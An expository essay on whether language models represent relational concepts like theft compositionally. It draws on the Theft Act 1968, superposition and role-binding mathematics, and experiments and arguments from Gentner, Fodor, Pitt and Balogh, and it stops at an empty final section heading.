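# Compositionality of relational features in language models

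## What it means for a relational concept to be built from simpler features

Theft is a relational concept because it holds between a taker, a thing taken and another person to whom the thing belongs. It is one of the few such concepts with an official list of parts. Under section 1 of the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits theft if he "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another" and intends to deprive the other of it permanently. Sections 2 to 6 cover the parts in turn: dishonesty, appropriation, property, belonging to another, and the intention to deprive.

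The legal definition of theft lists its parts, such as taking something and another person owning it. A language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, isn't given such a list and learns what "steal", "own" and "borrow" mean from text that uses them. Researchers studying the compositionality of relational features ask whether the model's internal representations of these meanings have parts at all like those in the legal definition. The model's internal state for a theft might contain one feature for taking and another for someone else's ownership, or it might contain a single feature for theft that can't be broken down into simpler ones.

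The statute's definition of theft is a good example of a concept built from simpler parts, but a poor guide to what researchers should expect to find. Some of its parts have parts of their own. Appropriation means any assumption of the rights of an owner, and property belongs to another if that person possesses it, controls it or has a proprietary right in it, so ownership comes up twice. Theft is in turn part of other offences, such as robbery, which section 8 defines as stealing plus the use or threat of force in order to steal. Most people would probably list lack of consent as one of the main parts of theft, but section 1 does not mention it. Consent enters through section 2, and only as the taker's belief that the owner would have agreed. Taking a bicycle without the owner's consent is a separate, minor offence under section 12, even if the taker does not mean to keep it.

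The everyday notion of theft, taking what belongs to someone else without their consent, is looser than the legal one. Linguists and psychologists disagree about whether ordinary verbs have definitions. Even if verbs do, a model could divide theft into components that no lawyer or dictionary uses.

### Hidden states, features and roles

A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, a list of some thousands of numbers, and that vector is the token's hidden state. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "something changes hands here". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the hidden state x as a weighted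 sum:

x = a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + … + aₘ·vₘ

Each v is a unit vector representing one feature. Each a measures how strongly that feature is present, and nearly all the a's are zero on any given input. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of x with v₁ is roughly a₁, so later layers can recover the feature.

The number of features, m, can exceed the number of dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This packing is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon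 are 72° apart, so when two neighbours are both fully active, reading off one of them gives 1 + cos 72°, or 1.31, instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

A model with thousands of dimensions has far more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It can have a theft direction alongside directions for taking, owning and consenting, so limited space does not determine which of them it uses. However, Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that superposition and free combination compete, since a network can fit many more features if they rarely occur together than if they combine freely. Taking and owning are part of many concepts, so they are probably not the easiest features to fit.

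Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Theft trivially meets the first definition, but only experiments can show whether it meets the third. They also point out that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to hidden state is linear. A model could need several layers to work out that a passage describes a theft, and then represent the result as a single direction in the hidden state.

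Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that those models use the circle to count forward through the week. By their test, a feature is reducible to simpler ones if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into components that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or that never occur together, like breeds of dog. Ownership, which ranges from full title to mere control, might well occupy a small multidimensional subspace too.

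The simpler features of a concept can be distinguished statistically only if they vary across the inputs. If every passage describes a theft, taking and another's ownership are always present, so no statistical test can separate them. An experimenter also needs passages describing near misses, such as borrowing, buying, finding and taking back one's own property.

Relational concepts also come with roles, the parts that participants play. Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, write robbery as a schema with three roles:

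robbery (thief, goods, victim)

Speakers can leave a role unfilled, as when they say that someone stole an election without naming the victim. Things that fill the same role may also have little else in common. Tulips resemble one another, but a bridge may join two river banks or two generations, and stolen goods may be a bicycle or an idea. So a model has to use the surrounding text to identify something as stolen or someone as an owner, because the properties of the thing or person alone don't determine this.

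### Splitting, separating and chaining

Saying that a model represents relations "compositionally" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is little help in judging the others.

*Splitting* concerns whether the meaning of a single relation divides into simpler features. For example, theft might divide into taking, another's ownership and lack of consent, and "mother" might divide into "female" and "parent".

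*Separating* means representing a relation apart from its participants. A model might store "capital of" as something it can apply to any country, or it might store only whole facts, one for France and one for Japan. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that models do separate the two. It found groups of features for particular countries and other groups for relations, such as facts about a country or the language to translate into. Eight of the ten country groups began in the model's first layer, while the relation groups were mostly in the last quarter to half of the layers. This suggests that ownership might also be found apart from owners, but it doesn't show whether relations can be split into simpler features. A group of features for "capital of" could be separate from China and Nigeria and still have no internal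 structure.

*Chaining* means applying one relation to the result of another. The mother of a person's mother is their grandmother, and a model has to go through the mother to reach the grandmother. Theft combines taking and owning, which hold of the same object at the same time, so there is no intermediate step. A model could treat "mother" as indivisible and still chain it, or represent "mother" as "female" plus "parent" and fail to apply it twice. The offence of handling stolen goods, in section 22 of the Theft Act, requires both combining and chaining. The handler receives goods from someone, and the goods count as stolen because of what an earlier person did to their owner.

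Splitting is the central question for ownership and theft. Separation also matters, because a theft feature tied to particular thieves would be of little use for representing thefts by anyone else.

### Four ways to store theft

The claim that the representation of theft is "built from" simpler ones can be tested only if it specifies how they are combined. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the principle of compositionality, which says that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts, is formally empty unless one restricts which functions are allowed. Without a restriction, some function will always map the parts to the whole.

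An **additive composite** is a sum of simpler feature vectors. For example, the hidden state for a theft contains v(taking) + v(another's property) + v(no consent) and no other component specific to theft. The model uses these three vectors for everything it does with thefts.

**A bound composite** has the same parts and also records which participant fills which role. *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020) writes composite concepts as a logical AND with shared variables. One of its examples is a relation between two five-square shapes, which holds if each shape is of the right type and one lies west of the other. In the same notation, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", everyday theft is roughly

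steals(x, y, z) ≡ takes(x, y) ∧ owns(z, y) ∧ ¬consents(z, x, y)

where x and z are different people. The repeated letters matter a good deal. The y that x takes must be the y that z owns, and the z who owns it must be the z who did not agree. A plain sum has no letters. Suppose that Anna borrows Ben's bicycle with his blessing and leaves Clara's umbrella where it is, because Clara has told her not to touch it. The story has a taking, other people's property and a refusal of consent, and nobody has stolen anything. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which a plain sum cannot tell apart. Several binding methods would let a network keep the letters straight, for instance by passing each participant's vector through a different matrix for each role.

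**A dedicated feature computed from simpler ones** is a single direction for theft that the model computes from features in earlier layers. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) models networks as layers of features, where each feature depends on only a few features in the previous layer. In one of its examples, the first layer computes ANDs of pairs and the second computes an OR over the results. Part of the legal definition of theft could be computed the same way. The first layer could compute "appropriates and another possesses it" and "appropriates and another controls it", and a feature in the second could fire if either is true.

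**A dedicated feature with no such parts** is also a single direction for theft, but no earlier features for taking or ownership feed into it. The model might have learned it from the words that often appear near "steal", "thief" and "burgled". The closest of Olah's examples is a code that has one neuron for each combination of shape and colour, such as red circle and red square, but no neuron for red.

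The predictions differ most clearly when an experimenter swaps the roles or removes a part.

| Hypothesis | Taker and owner change places | Experimenter removes "belongs to another" in an early layer | Experimenter removes it in a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive composite | Hidden state stays the same | Theft turns into ordinary taking | Theft turns into ordinary taking |
| Bound composite | Hidden state changes, though the same parts remain readable | Theft turns into ordinary taking | Theft turns into ordinary taking, if the removal also catches the role-tagged copy |
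| Dedicated feature, computed from parts | Theft direction stays on | Theft direction switches off | Theft direction stays on |
| Dedicated feature, no parts | Theft direction stays on | Theft direction stays on | Theft direction stays on |

"Late" here means after the layer in which the model would compute a theft direction if it had one. In a late layer the two kinds of dedicated feature look identical, so separating them takes an experiment on the earlier layers. Another test uses descriptions of theft that avoid its usual vocabulary. If Anna rides off on Ben's bicycle while he shouts at her to stop, a direction computed from parts should activate because all the parts are present, while a direction without parts should activate only to the extent that the model has learned to associate similar wordings with theft. The difference is smaller in practice because a large model has trained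 on an enormous number of such wordings.

A dedicated feature for theft does not record who stole from whom, so a model that has one still needs some way to bind each participant to a role. The hypotheses can also be true together. A model might represent theft as a sum of simpler features in its early layers and as a dedicated feature in later ones, or use both in the same hidden state.

### A logical AND is composite without being a sum

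A concept can be built from parts without being their sum, as the simplest composite shows.

Let a₁ be 1 if a passage describes a taking and 0 otherwise, and let a₂ be 1 if the object involved belongs to someone else and 0 otherwise. Ignoring consent, a theft signal should be 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum c + b₁·a₁ + b₂·a₂ can produce this signal. The sum must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so c = 0. It must also be 0 when only one input is 1, so b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0. But then it is also 0 when both inputs are 1. The sum lacks the part of the signal that depends on the two inputs jointly, which researchers measure as the interaction term.

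A single artificial neuron can supply it. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the identity

ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) = a₁ AND a₂

In the four cases, the quantity in brackets is −1, 0, 0 and 1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0, 0 and 1. With consent added back as a third input, the neuron subtracts 2 instead of 1. If the network writes the result along a new direction v(theft), it has a dedicated feature that depends completely on its parts but is not their sum. A departure from additivity is therefore evidence against the additive composite but not against the other three hypotheses. A small departure may be only weak evidence. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained ReLU networks on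 artificial languages with no interaction built in, and 45% of the runs still showed a detectable interaction, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

The neuron also shows why a dedicated feature does not solve the problem of roles. In the story of Ben's bicycle and Clara's umbrella, all three inputs are 1, so the neuron fires even though there was no theft. To avoid this error, the model has to give the neuron inputs that already concern the same object and the same owner. Stories that attach the right parts to the wrong participants would therefore make a good experiment, even if theft has its own direction.

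A network with a separate neuron for every pair of m features would need m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network can compute the AND of every pair with far fewer when few features are active at a time. Each neuron in their construction checks whether at least two features from a random subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets include both taking and ownership gives a good estimate of whether both are active. If each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. A model that computes theft from its parts therefore need not have a neuron dedicated to theft.

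They also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights allows an approximate linear readout of every pairwise AND. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests more broadly that any Boolean circuit over sparse yes-or-no features can be read out linearly, within some error, if the features are stored in sufficiently random directions. These results concern idealised features that are either on or off, and ownership in real text is probably less clear-cut. Still, they imply that a researcher can read "takes what belongs to another" from a model that never learned to compute it.

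The same ambiguity arises without any random weights. If a model represents theft by adding perpendicular directions for taking and for another's property, then measuring the hidden state along v(taking) + v(another's property) gives 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when only one is, and 2 when both are. A cut-off at 1.5 picks out the thefts perfectly, although the state contains no separate theft direction. Olah describes the reverse case. In the code with one neuron per combination of shape and colour, a linear classifier can detect red by adding up the neurons for red shapes, although he would not say that the network has a feature for red. A researcher could likewise detect taking by adding up a model's separate, indivisible features for stealing, borrowing and buying. Detecting a concept or its parts with a linear classifier therefore does not show whether the model represents the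 concept as a composite or as a unit.

### What each method can show

Most of the evidence comes from three methods. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from hidden states. It can show that the information is easy to read from those states, but not that the model uses it or stores it as a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It can show whether theft, taking and ownership each have their own dictionary entry, though the entries depend on how the SAE was trained as well as on the model. In a causal intervention, an experimenter changes a hidden state and observes how the output changes. This can show that the model relies on a direction in the hidden state, and interventions at early and late layers can show whether a theft feature is computed from simpler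 features or has no parts.

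## Arguments from linguistics and psychology about the parts of verb meanings

Linguists and psychologists argued about whether the meanings of verbs such as "steal" have parts long before anyone could look for those parts in a language model. In 1972 Roger Schank proposed conceptual dependency, a theory in which about eleven primitive actions are enough to describe any event. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) lists the primitives, which include ATRANS (the transfer of possession or ownership), PTRANS (physical movement) and MTRANS (the transfer of information). Giving, buying and stealing all fall under ATRANS. Mailing someone a book combines ATRANS with PTRANS, because the book changes both owner and location.

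Schank's grouping explains what stealing has in common with giving, but ATRANS alone doesn't distinguish them. ATRANS also covers both possession and ownership, but a theft transfers only possession, so the victim still owns the bicycle.

David Dowty's 1991 theory of proto-roles breaks up the roles of a verb's participants instead of the action. Ferraro, Poliak and colleagues (2017) explain in *Frame-Based Continuous Lexical Semantics through Exponential Family Tensor Factorization and Semantic Proto-Roles* that Dowty replaced indivisible labels such as "agent" and "patient" (the one acted on) with clusters of properties that a verb entails about its participants. A typical proto-agent takes part willingly or manipulates something, and a typical proto-patient changes or feels the effects of the action. Other researchers later collected ratings, on a five-point scale, of how likely each property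 is to hold for thousands of verb-participant pairs. Researchers could then train probes on these ratings.

Proto-roles capture whether a participant acts willingly, which ATRANS does not. A seller and a victim of theft both lose an object, but only the seller takes part willingly. Willingness alone isn't enough to identify theft, though, because a thief is just as unwilling to give up a stolen bicycle when its owner takes it back.

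### Gentner's experiments on verbs of possession

The psychologist Dedre Gentner tested whether people store verbs of possession as sets of components. Gentner (1975), in *Evidence for the Psychological Reality of Semantic Components*, starts from a state, POSS, that holds between a person and an object for some period. The component TRANSF is a change in that state:

POSS(X, Z) before time T → POSS(Y, Z) after time T

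TRANSF is close to Schank's ATRANS, but Schank treated the transfer as a single act, whereas Gentner built it from a change and a state. She preferred her version partly because it shows how "give" is related to "have". Two more components, DO and CAUSE, identify whose action causes the transfer. X gives Z to Y if X's action causes it, and Y takes Z from X if Y's action causes it. OBLIG is a social or moral obligation to do something, and CONTR is an agreement that puts both parties under such an obligation.

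Gentner predicted that children would learn the verbs with fewer components first, and that they would treat a complex verb as the simpler verb it contains. She asked 70 children, aged three and a half to eight and a half, to act out sentences such as "Make Ernie buy a car from Bert" with two dolls, some toys and play money.

| Order of learning | Verbs | Added to DO, CAUSE and TRANSF | Common early mistake |
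|---|---|---|---|
| First | give, take | Nothing | |
| Second | pay | Obligation, money | Handing back the object |
| Second | trade | Mutual obligation | Moving objects one way only |
| Third | buy, sell, spend money | Mutual obligation, money | Treating "buy" as "take", "sell" as "give" and "spend" as "give money away" |

The order fitted the prediction closely. A child did well on a verb without doing well on at least one verb from every simpler group in only 2 of 102 possible cases. The mistakes are more informative than the order. Young children ignored the money when they acted out "buy", but they usually moved the toy in the right direction. To check that they weren't just copying the word order of "take" and "give" sentences, Gentner gave 38 of the children other wordings, such as "Make Ernie buy from Bert a car". They still moved the toy the right way in at least 87% of trials, although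 only four of the youngest children were tested this way.

The order has other possible explanations. Buying involves two transfers and some grasp of money, so it is harder to act out than giving, as well as more complex in meaning. "Pay" partly answers this objection, because it involves only one transfer and children still learned it after "give", but it also involves money.

It is also unclear how much we can infer about the verb meaning an adult stores from how a child learns it. Stringer (2012) argues from an experiment with children as young as two years and ten months that children acquire verb concepts piecemeal, and that the concepts must therefore be compositional. The conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a child could learn "buy" in stages and end up with a single unit, much as a network can compute a dedicated feature from simpler ones.

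Gentner also tested adults' memory. In one experiment they heard 40 sentences, including sets of three such as "Ida received the backpack", "Ida borrowed the tablecloth" and "Ida ruined the drafting set". Receiving and borrowing both involve a change of possession, but ruining does not. Gentner deliberately overloaded her subjects' memory, and only 31% of their responses were correct. In another 8% they recalled an object with the wrong verb, and 81% of these mix-ups were between the two similar verbs, compared with the third expected by chance.

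People could confuse two verbs because the verbs share components of meaning, or because their whole meanings are similar. Gentner, in *Testing The Psychological Reality of a Representational Model*, reports that the overlap between verbs' components predicted confusions only slightly better than people's ratings of how similar the verbs were, and the difference was not statistically significant. Language models raise the same problem, since the directions for "steal" and "borrow" could lie close together because both contain a direction for taking, or because the model learned two indivisible directions that are similar.

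Another of the 1975 experiments avoids part of this problem. People heard a story that ended "Max finally gave Sam the ten dollars". In one version Max owed Sam money, and in the other Sam had only asked for some. When people who had heard about the debt recalled the story, 31% used "paid" and 17% "paid back", while 30% correctly used "gave". Among those who had heard the other version, nobody used "paid" or "paid back", and about a third used "loaned". Neither version contained the word "pay", so the people who used it must have combined the giving with the debt. They may have imagined the situation and then looked for a verb to describe it, in which case the meaning of "pay" needn't have any parts.

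The best evidence that components connect particular participants comes from a third kind of memory test. Gentner (1981), in *Verb semantic structures in memory for sentences*, compared two predictions. If extra components are a burden on memory, people should remember less of a sentence that has a complex verb. If the components link the participants, people should remember more, but only where the verb adds links between the nouns in question. One set of sentences went roughly like this:

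- Ida gave her tenants a clock.
- Ida mailed her tenants a clock.
- Ida sold her tenants a clock.

"Mailed" adds a method of delivery, while "sold" adds a payment from the tenants to Ida. People given "Ida" as a cue recalled "tenants" better after "sold" than after either of the other verbs. Across three experiments, the number of connecting components predicted recall, but the total number did not. This result would be expected if a verb's meaning were a bound composite, with its parts attached to particular people. However, selling also involves an extra participant, the money, so the number of roles might explain the result without any components.

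None of this work tested "steal". Gentner remarks that OBLIG would not apply to a man who is being robbed, since he hasn't accepted any obligation. "Y steals Z from X" would therefore have the same components in her list as "Y takes Z from X". Her results support the idea that transfer and possession are parts of several verbs, but they provide no evidence about the absence of consent.

### Fodor's case against definitions

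The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1970 that "kill" doesn't mean "cause to die". If a poisoner tampers with a drink on Saturday and the victim dies on Sunday, the poisoner caused the victim to die on Sunday by tampering with the drink on Saturday. But it is odd to say that the poisoner killed the victim on Sunday by tampering with the drink on Saturday. "Cause to die" describes two events, each of which can have its own date, while "kill" seems to describe only one.

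The same problem affects Gentner's analysis of "give". Anna can cause Ben to have a book on Thursday by posting it on Monday, but we would hardly say that she gives it to him on Thursday by posting it on Monday. So "give" can't simply be an abbreviation of "cause to have". Its meaning could still have components that other words in the sentence can't modify. A dedicated feature for giving, computed from features for causing and having, could behave this way if later layers had access only to the result.

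Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*, extended the attack to definitions in general. One of their arguments concerns inferences such as the one from "John killed Mary" to "Mary died". A defender of definitions would say that this inference holds because dying is part of what "kill" means. According to Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, Fodor and his co-authors answer that "cause to die" doesn't license the inference by itself, and that a definition of "cause" wouldn't help even if there were one. They also point out that "blue" implies "coloured", although no second property could be added to "coloured" to produce "blue".

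They propose to explain such inferences with meaning postulates, which are rules connecting whole words. One rule might be that if x kills y, then y dies. The rules for "steal" would include that if x steals y from z, then x takes y. A person who had these rules could draw all the right conclusions about thefts while storing "steal" as a single unit.

The other main argument from Fodor and his co-authors is experimental. If people understand a verb by unpacking its definition, a hidden "cause" in the verb should measurably affect how they understand a sentence. The researchers tested this with people's judgements of how closely related two words in a sentence seem. In "the poisoner killed the guest", "the guest" would be the subject of a hidden "die", so it would be further from "the poisoner" in the sentence's underlying structure than the object of a simple verb is from its subject. The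 researchers did not find the differences that such a structure should produce.

The test, which relied on judgements of relatedness, may not have been able to detect hidden structure in causative verbs. *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs* (1986) reports, using three techniques, that these judgements don't track structural distance at any level of linguistic representation. They do depend on other things, such as how concrete the nouns are and how directly one participant affects the other. If so, the null result is not evidence for or against hidden structure.

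Results from reaction times are also mixed. In the 1970s Gentner found no evidence that complex verbs take longer to understand than simple ones, and she didn't think a theory of components had to predict that they would. McKoon and Macfarland later ran four experiments, reported in *Event templates in the lexical representations of verbs*, that classified verbs by their event templates. A template specifies the participants in an event and the relations among them. People took longer to recognise a verb as a word when its template was more complex, and longer to process sentences containing it. This suggests that some relational structure affects how people process a verb, but the templates are much coarser than a definition of theft.

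Pitt's main reply is that a word can have semantic structure without having a definition. "Blue" might contain "coloured" plus something that no other word expresses. He calls such a word primitive, because nobody can define it, but not simple, because it has structure. He also denies that the parts of a meaning have to be joined by "and". For example, a polygon is a closed, rectilinear plane figure, but Pitt says it is a *kind* of plane figure and not a kind of rectilinear thing. Standard logic doesn't capture this difference, because "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A".

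Theft has the same lopsided structure. It is a kind of taking, not a kind of being owned by someone else, but the formula "takes and owns and does not consent" gives all three parts equal status, as does a sum of vectors. If a model's representation of theft reflects this difference, a list of features would miss part of that representation even if every feature on the list were correct.

Pitt's arguments show that the case against decomposition is weaker than many cognitive scientists had assumed. They give less support to the claim that any given verb's meaning has parts. Rules linking whole words can produce the same inferences as shared components, and the experiments measured only people's answers and response times.

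### Is ownership one relation or many?

Many breakdowns of theft treat ownership as a single part, but legal philosophers disagree about whether it is one. A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay *Ownership* analyses it as a collection of "incidents", including the rights to possess, use, manage and receive income from a thing. On this view, an owner can lose some of these rights and still own the thing, as a landlord does by letting a flat. Other philosophers treat ownership as one basic relation, often a right to exclude everyone else, and regard the other rights as consequences of it.

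Gentner makes a similar distinction. If Sam has a large kettle and a nice apartment, he has the right to use both in the normal way. He can sell the kettle, but saying that he has the apartment doesn't imply that he can sell it. Ownership is also normally exclusive, so Sam no longer has his kettle after he gives it to a friend, whereas he can give her a good time and still have one himself. Gentner treats these looser uses of "have" as metaphorical extensions that keep some elements of ownership and drop others.

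For convenience, Gentner then treats POSS as a single component, but she also writes that her components are not basic units of thought and that some of them can probably be analysed further. The number of parts in "steal" therefore depends on where the analysis stops. A model could have separate features for the right to use something and the right to sell it, and no feature for ownership in general. Or it could have one ownership feature and derive the rights from it. A researcher who tests only "owns" and "does not own" could not tell the difference, because the rights would be either all present or all absent. Tenants, borrowers and people minding a friend's shop would make better test cases, because they have some of the rights without the others.

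### Recovering Schank's primitives by compression

One objection to Schank is that he chose his primitives by intuition. Balogh asked whether an algorithm that searches for the shortest description of many events would find the same primitives.

The algorithm takes pairs of lists as input instead of sentences. For each event, one list describes the world before it and the other describes the world after it. When John gives Mary a book, the second list has (Mary, has, book) in place of (John, has, book). The algorithm starts with four general operators, which add a fact, remove a fact, change a value, or move a property from one person to another. In its "wake" phase, it searches for a sequence of operators that accounts for each event. In its "sleep" phase, it looks for operators that recur with the same relation or in the same pairs, and adds specialised versions to its library if they shorten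 the total description, which includes the description of the library itself.

In the gift example, the algorithm uses 5 units to select the general operator for moving a property and fill its four slots with John, Mary, "has" and the book. A specialised operator with "has" built in takes 4 units per use, plus 5 units once to add it to the library, so it saves units overall only after the fifth use.

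The algorithm produced 14 operators from 500 artificial events. One moved "has" from one person to another, like ATRANS. Others changed a location, like PTRANS, or added a piece of knowledge, like MTRANS. The algorithm also combined the first two into an operator for mailing things. The library accounted for every event, whereas Balogh's version of Schank's primitives accounted for 81 out of 100.

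The result depends heavily on the input data. The relation "has" was already in the data, so the algorithm found that it was useful but did not have to discover possession itself. Balogh generated the artificial events from templates that he had sorted by Schank's categories, with "give", "sell", "donate" and "steal" in the same category. If Ben steals Anna's book, the record loses (Anna, has, book) and gains (Ben, has, book), as it would if she gave it to him, so compressing the records cannot recover the difference between stealing and giving.

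Balogh writes that the transfer of possession can't be broken down without losing the link between one person's loss and the other's gain. But in one of his own tests, he started the algorithm with only the operators for adding and removing a fact, so any transfer had to be composed of a loss and a gain. The algorithm still found counterparts of Schank's three main primitives, and its library was slightly more efficient, at 26.4 bits per event compared with 27.4.

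Balogh also used two collections written by people. ATOMIC describes the causes and effects of everyday events, and GLUCOSE explains events in short stories. Schank's primitives accounted for 9.9% of a sample of 2,000 events from ATOMIC and 31.3% of one from GLUCOSE. The most common operators in ATOMIC concerned what people want, feel and are like. These are close to the categories ATOMIC uses to organize its descriptions, so they may reflect those categories as much as the events. Possession appeared mainly as an operator that adds "has" without recording that anyone lost anything, so it can't distinguish stealing a bicycle from finding one.

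He regards the operators as close to universal because a library learned from one collection also works on the other. The figures support this only weakly. The library learned from GLUCOSE needed 35.7 bits per event on ATOMIC, the same as the four general operators needed without any learning. The library learned from ATOMIC saved half a bit per event on GLUCOSE, 33.1 compared with 33.6.

The paper shows that transfer of possession is a useful unit for describing events once someone has recorded who has what. It doesn't examine a neural network, despite the word "neurons" in its title. A language model is also under some pressure to use its capacity efficiently, but it has to learn from text that people possess things, and it is trained to predict the next token. Balogh suggests an experiment on a language-model architecture called Baby Dragon Hatchling, in which connections strengthen as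 the model processes related concepts. He predicts that neurons related to possession would become active together whenever the model processes text about giving, buying or stealing.

### What the debate predicts for language models

The debate is more useful as a source of predictions about language models, which researchers can test by inspecting and changing a model's intermediate states. Evidence about human memory and child development doesn't settle how a model represents theft, because children learn "give" partly by handing things over, while a model learns it from a large amount of text.

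If Schank and Gentner's approach holds for models, the hidden states for giving, buying and stealing should share a feature for transfer, and removing it should affect all three. Gentner's version also predicts a link to the feature for having something. Neither prediction covers how stealing differs from other kinds of taking. To represent that difference, a model would need something like Dowty's willingness, applied to the owner, and a record of who the owner is.

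Fodor's view predicts that the features activate in a different order. A model that stores "steal" as a unit could still activate a feature for taking, because it has learned that stealing implies taking. The theft feature would activate first and then trigger the taking feature. Finding both features in the same late layer would be compatible with either view. An experimenter who removes the taking feature at an early layer would also have to remove the theft feature and check whether the taking feature disappears.

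Gentner's story about Max and Sam suggests a test in which the parts of a theft are spread over several sentences. A passage could say in separate sentences that Ben took an umbrella, that it is Clara's, and that she had refused to lend it. A control passage would state the same facts about different umbrellas. If the hidden states for the first passage resemble those for an explicit theft, and those for the control do not, the model has combined information from separate sentences.

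Pitt's point about "blue" affects what would count as a failure of compositionality. If researchers found a large interaction term in a model's representation of theft, Fodor could take it as a sign that theft was never made of its proposed parts. Pitt could reply that theft contains those parts along with something that has no name of its own. Researchers can't decide between these views from the size of the interaction term, but they might be able to by testing what the model does without each part.

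## How a vector can record who owns and who takes

A model could have a feature for every part of theft and still confuse thefts with other events, if it doesn't record which person did what. Compare two sentences:

- Ann took Bob's bike without asking.
- Bob took his bike back from Ann without asking.

Both mention Ann, Bob and a bike that somebody owns, and both describe a taking without permission. If the hidden state is a plain sum of vectors for these features, it is the same for both sentences:

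v(Ann) + v(Bob) + v(bike) + v(taking) + v(ownership) + v(not asking)

Only the first sentence describes a theft in the everyday sense, because theft requires the taker and the owner to be different people. The sum does not record whether they are different.

Adding each person's vector once for every role they fill doesn't record who fills which role. Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob be (0, 1), and count three roles: the taker, the owner and the holder, who has the bike beforehand. When Ann steals Bob's bike, the sum is Ann + Bob + Bob, or (1, 2). When Bob takes it back, the sum is Bob + Bob + Ann, which is also (1, 2). Without the holder, the theft and the recovery have different sums, (1, 1) and (0, 2), but then Ann stealing Bob's bike has the same sum as Bob stealing Ann's.

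The problem is much older than language models. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1961. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in representing relations like these.

When the additive composite from the first section appears in a late layer, it still depends on some form of binding in an earlier one. The composite would distinguish the recovery because it contains v(another's property) in place of v(ownership), and the recovery would lack v(another's property). But "another's" means belonging to someone other than the taker, so the model has to compare the taker with the owner before it can add that vector.

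### A matrix for each role

One remedy is to pass each participant's vector through a matrix that belongs to the role. Wattenberg and Viégas write the ordered pair of x and y as

r = Ax + By

where x could be the taker and y the owner. Suppose that A leaves vectors alone and B gives them a quarter turn clockwise, so that Ann as owner becomes (0, −1) and Bob as owner becomes (1, 0).

| Event | Taker + owner | A(taker) + B(owner) | Theft? |
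|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes Bob's bike | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | Yes |
| Bob takes Ann's bike | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Yes |
| Ann takes back her own bike | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | No |
| Bob takes back his own bike | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | No |

The two matrices produce four different vectors, so the hidden state now records who took the bike and who owned it. But the four points form a square with the thefts at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the thefts from the recoveries.

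Better matrices or more dimensions would not change this. A linear classifier's score for A(taker) + B(owner) is one number for the taker plus another for the owner. Ann and Bob each appear once as taker and once as owner across the two thefts, and the same is true of the two recoveries. The thefts therefore have the same total score as the recoveries, so no cut-off can have both thefts above it and both recoveries below it.

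A model can get around this with a nonlinear step. In the table, both thefts have a second coordinate of 0, while the recoveries have −1 and 1. One ReLU neuron could detect the positive value and another the negative one, and adding their outputs would give 1 for the recoveries and 0 for the thefts. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work suggesting that language models compute such "one or the other but not both" features.

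Researchers can use a linear probe to test whether a hidden state contains more than role-tagged participants. If the probe can separate thefts from recoveries when each person appears equally often as taker and as owner, the model must already have compared the taker with the owner, unless the probe is relying on a word such as "back".

Two dimensions are too few to read the participants back separately, because Bob as owner and Ann as taker have the same vector. With thousands of dimensions and random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, the role-tagged vectors are nearly perpendicular. A later layer can then check whether Ann is the taker by taking the dot product of r with A·v(Ann). Each additional role increases interference, because it adds another copy of every feature to the same space.

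Attention does something similar when it copies information between tokens in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each attention head multiplies what it copies by a matrix and adds the result to the receiving token's hidden state. Wattenberg and Viégas compare this to writing in overlapping slots in the same space. The analogy isn't exact, because a head's matrix can carry over only part of a vector, and different heads' matrices don't necessarily keep their outputs separate.

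Role matrices can also be nested. If Ann takes a bike that Bob stole from Cal, a model could build a vector for Bob's theft and multiply it by another matrix to attach it to Ann's taking. Bob's vector passes through two matrices and Ann's through only one, so the two takers remain distinct. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that transformers could represent shallow structures this way, but they know of no proposal in the literature for exactly this mechanism.

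### Tensor products of people and roles

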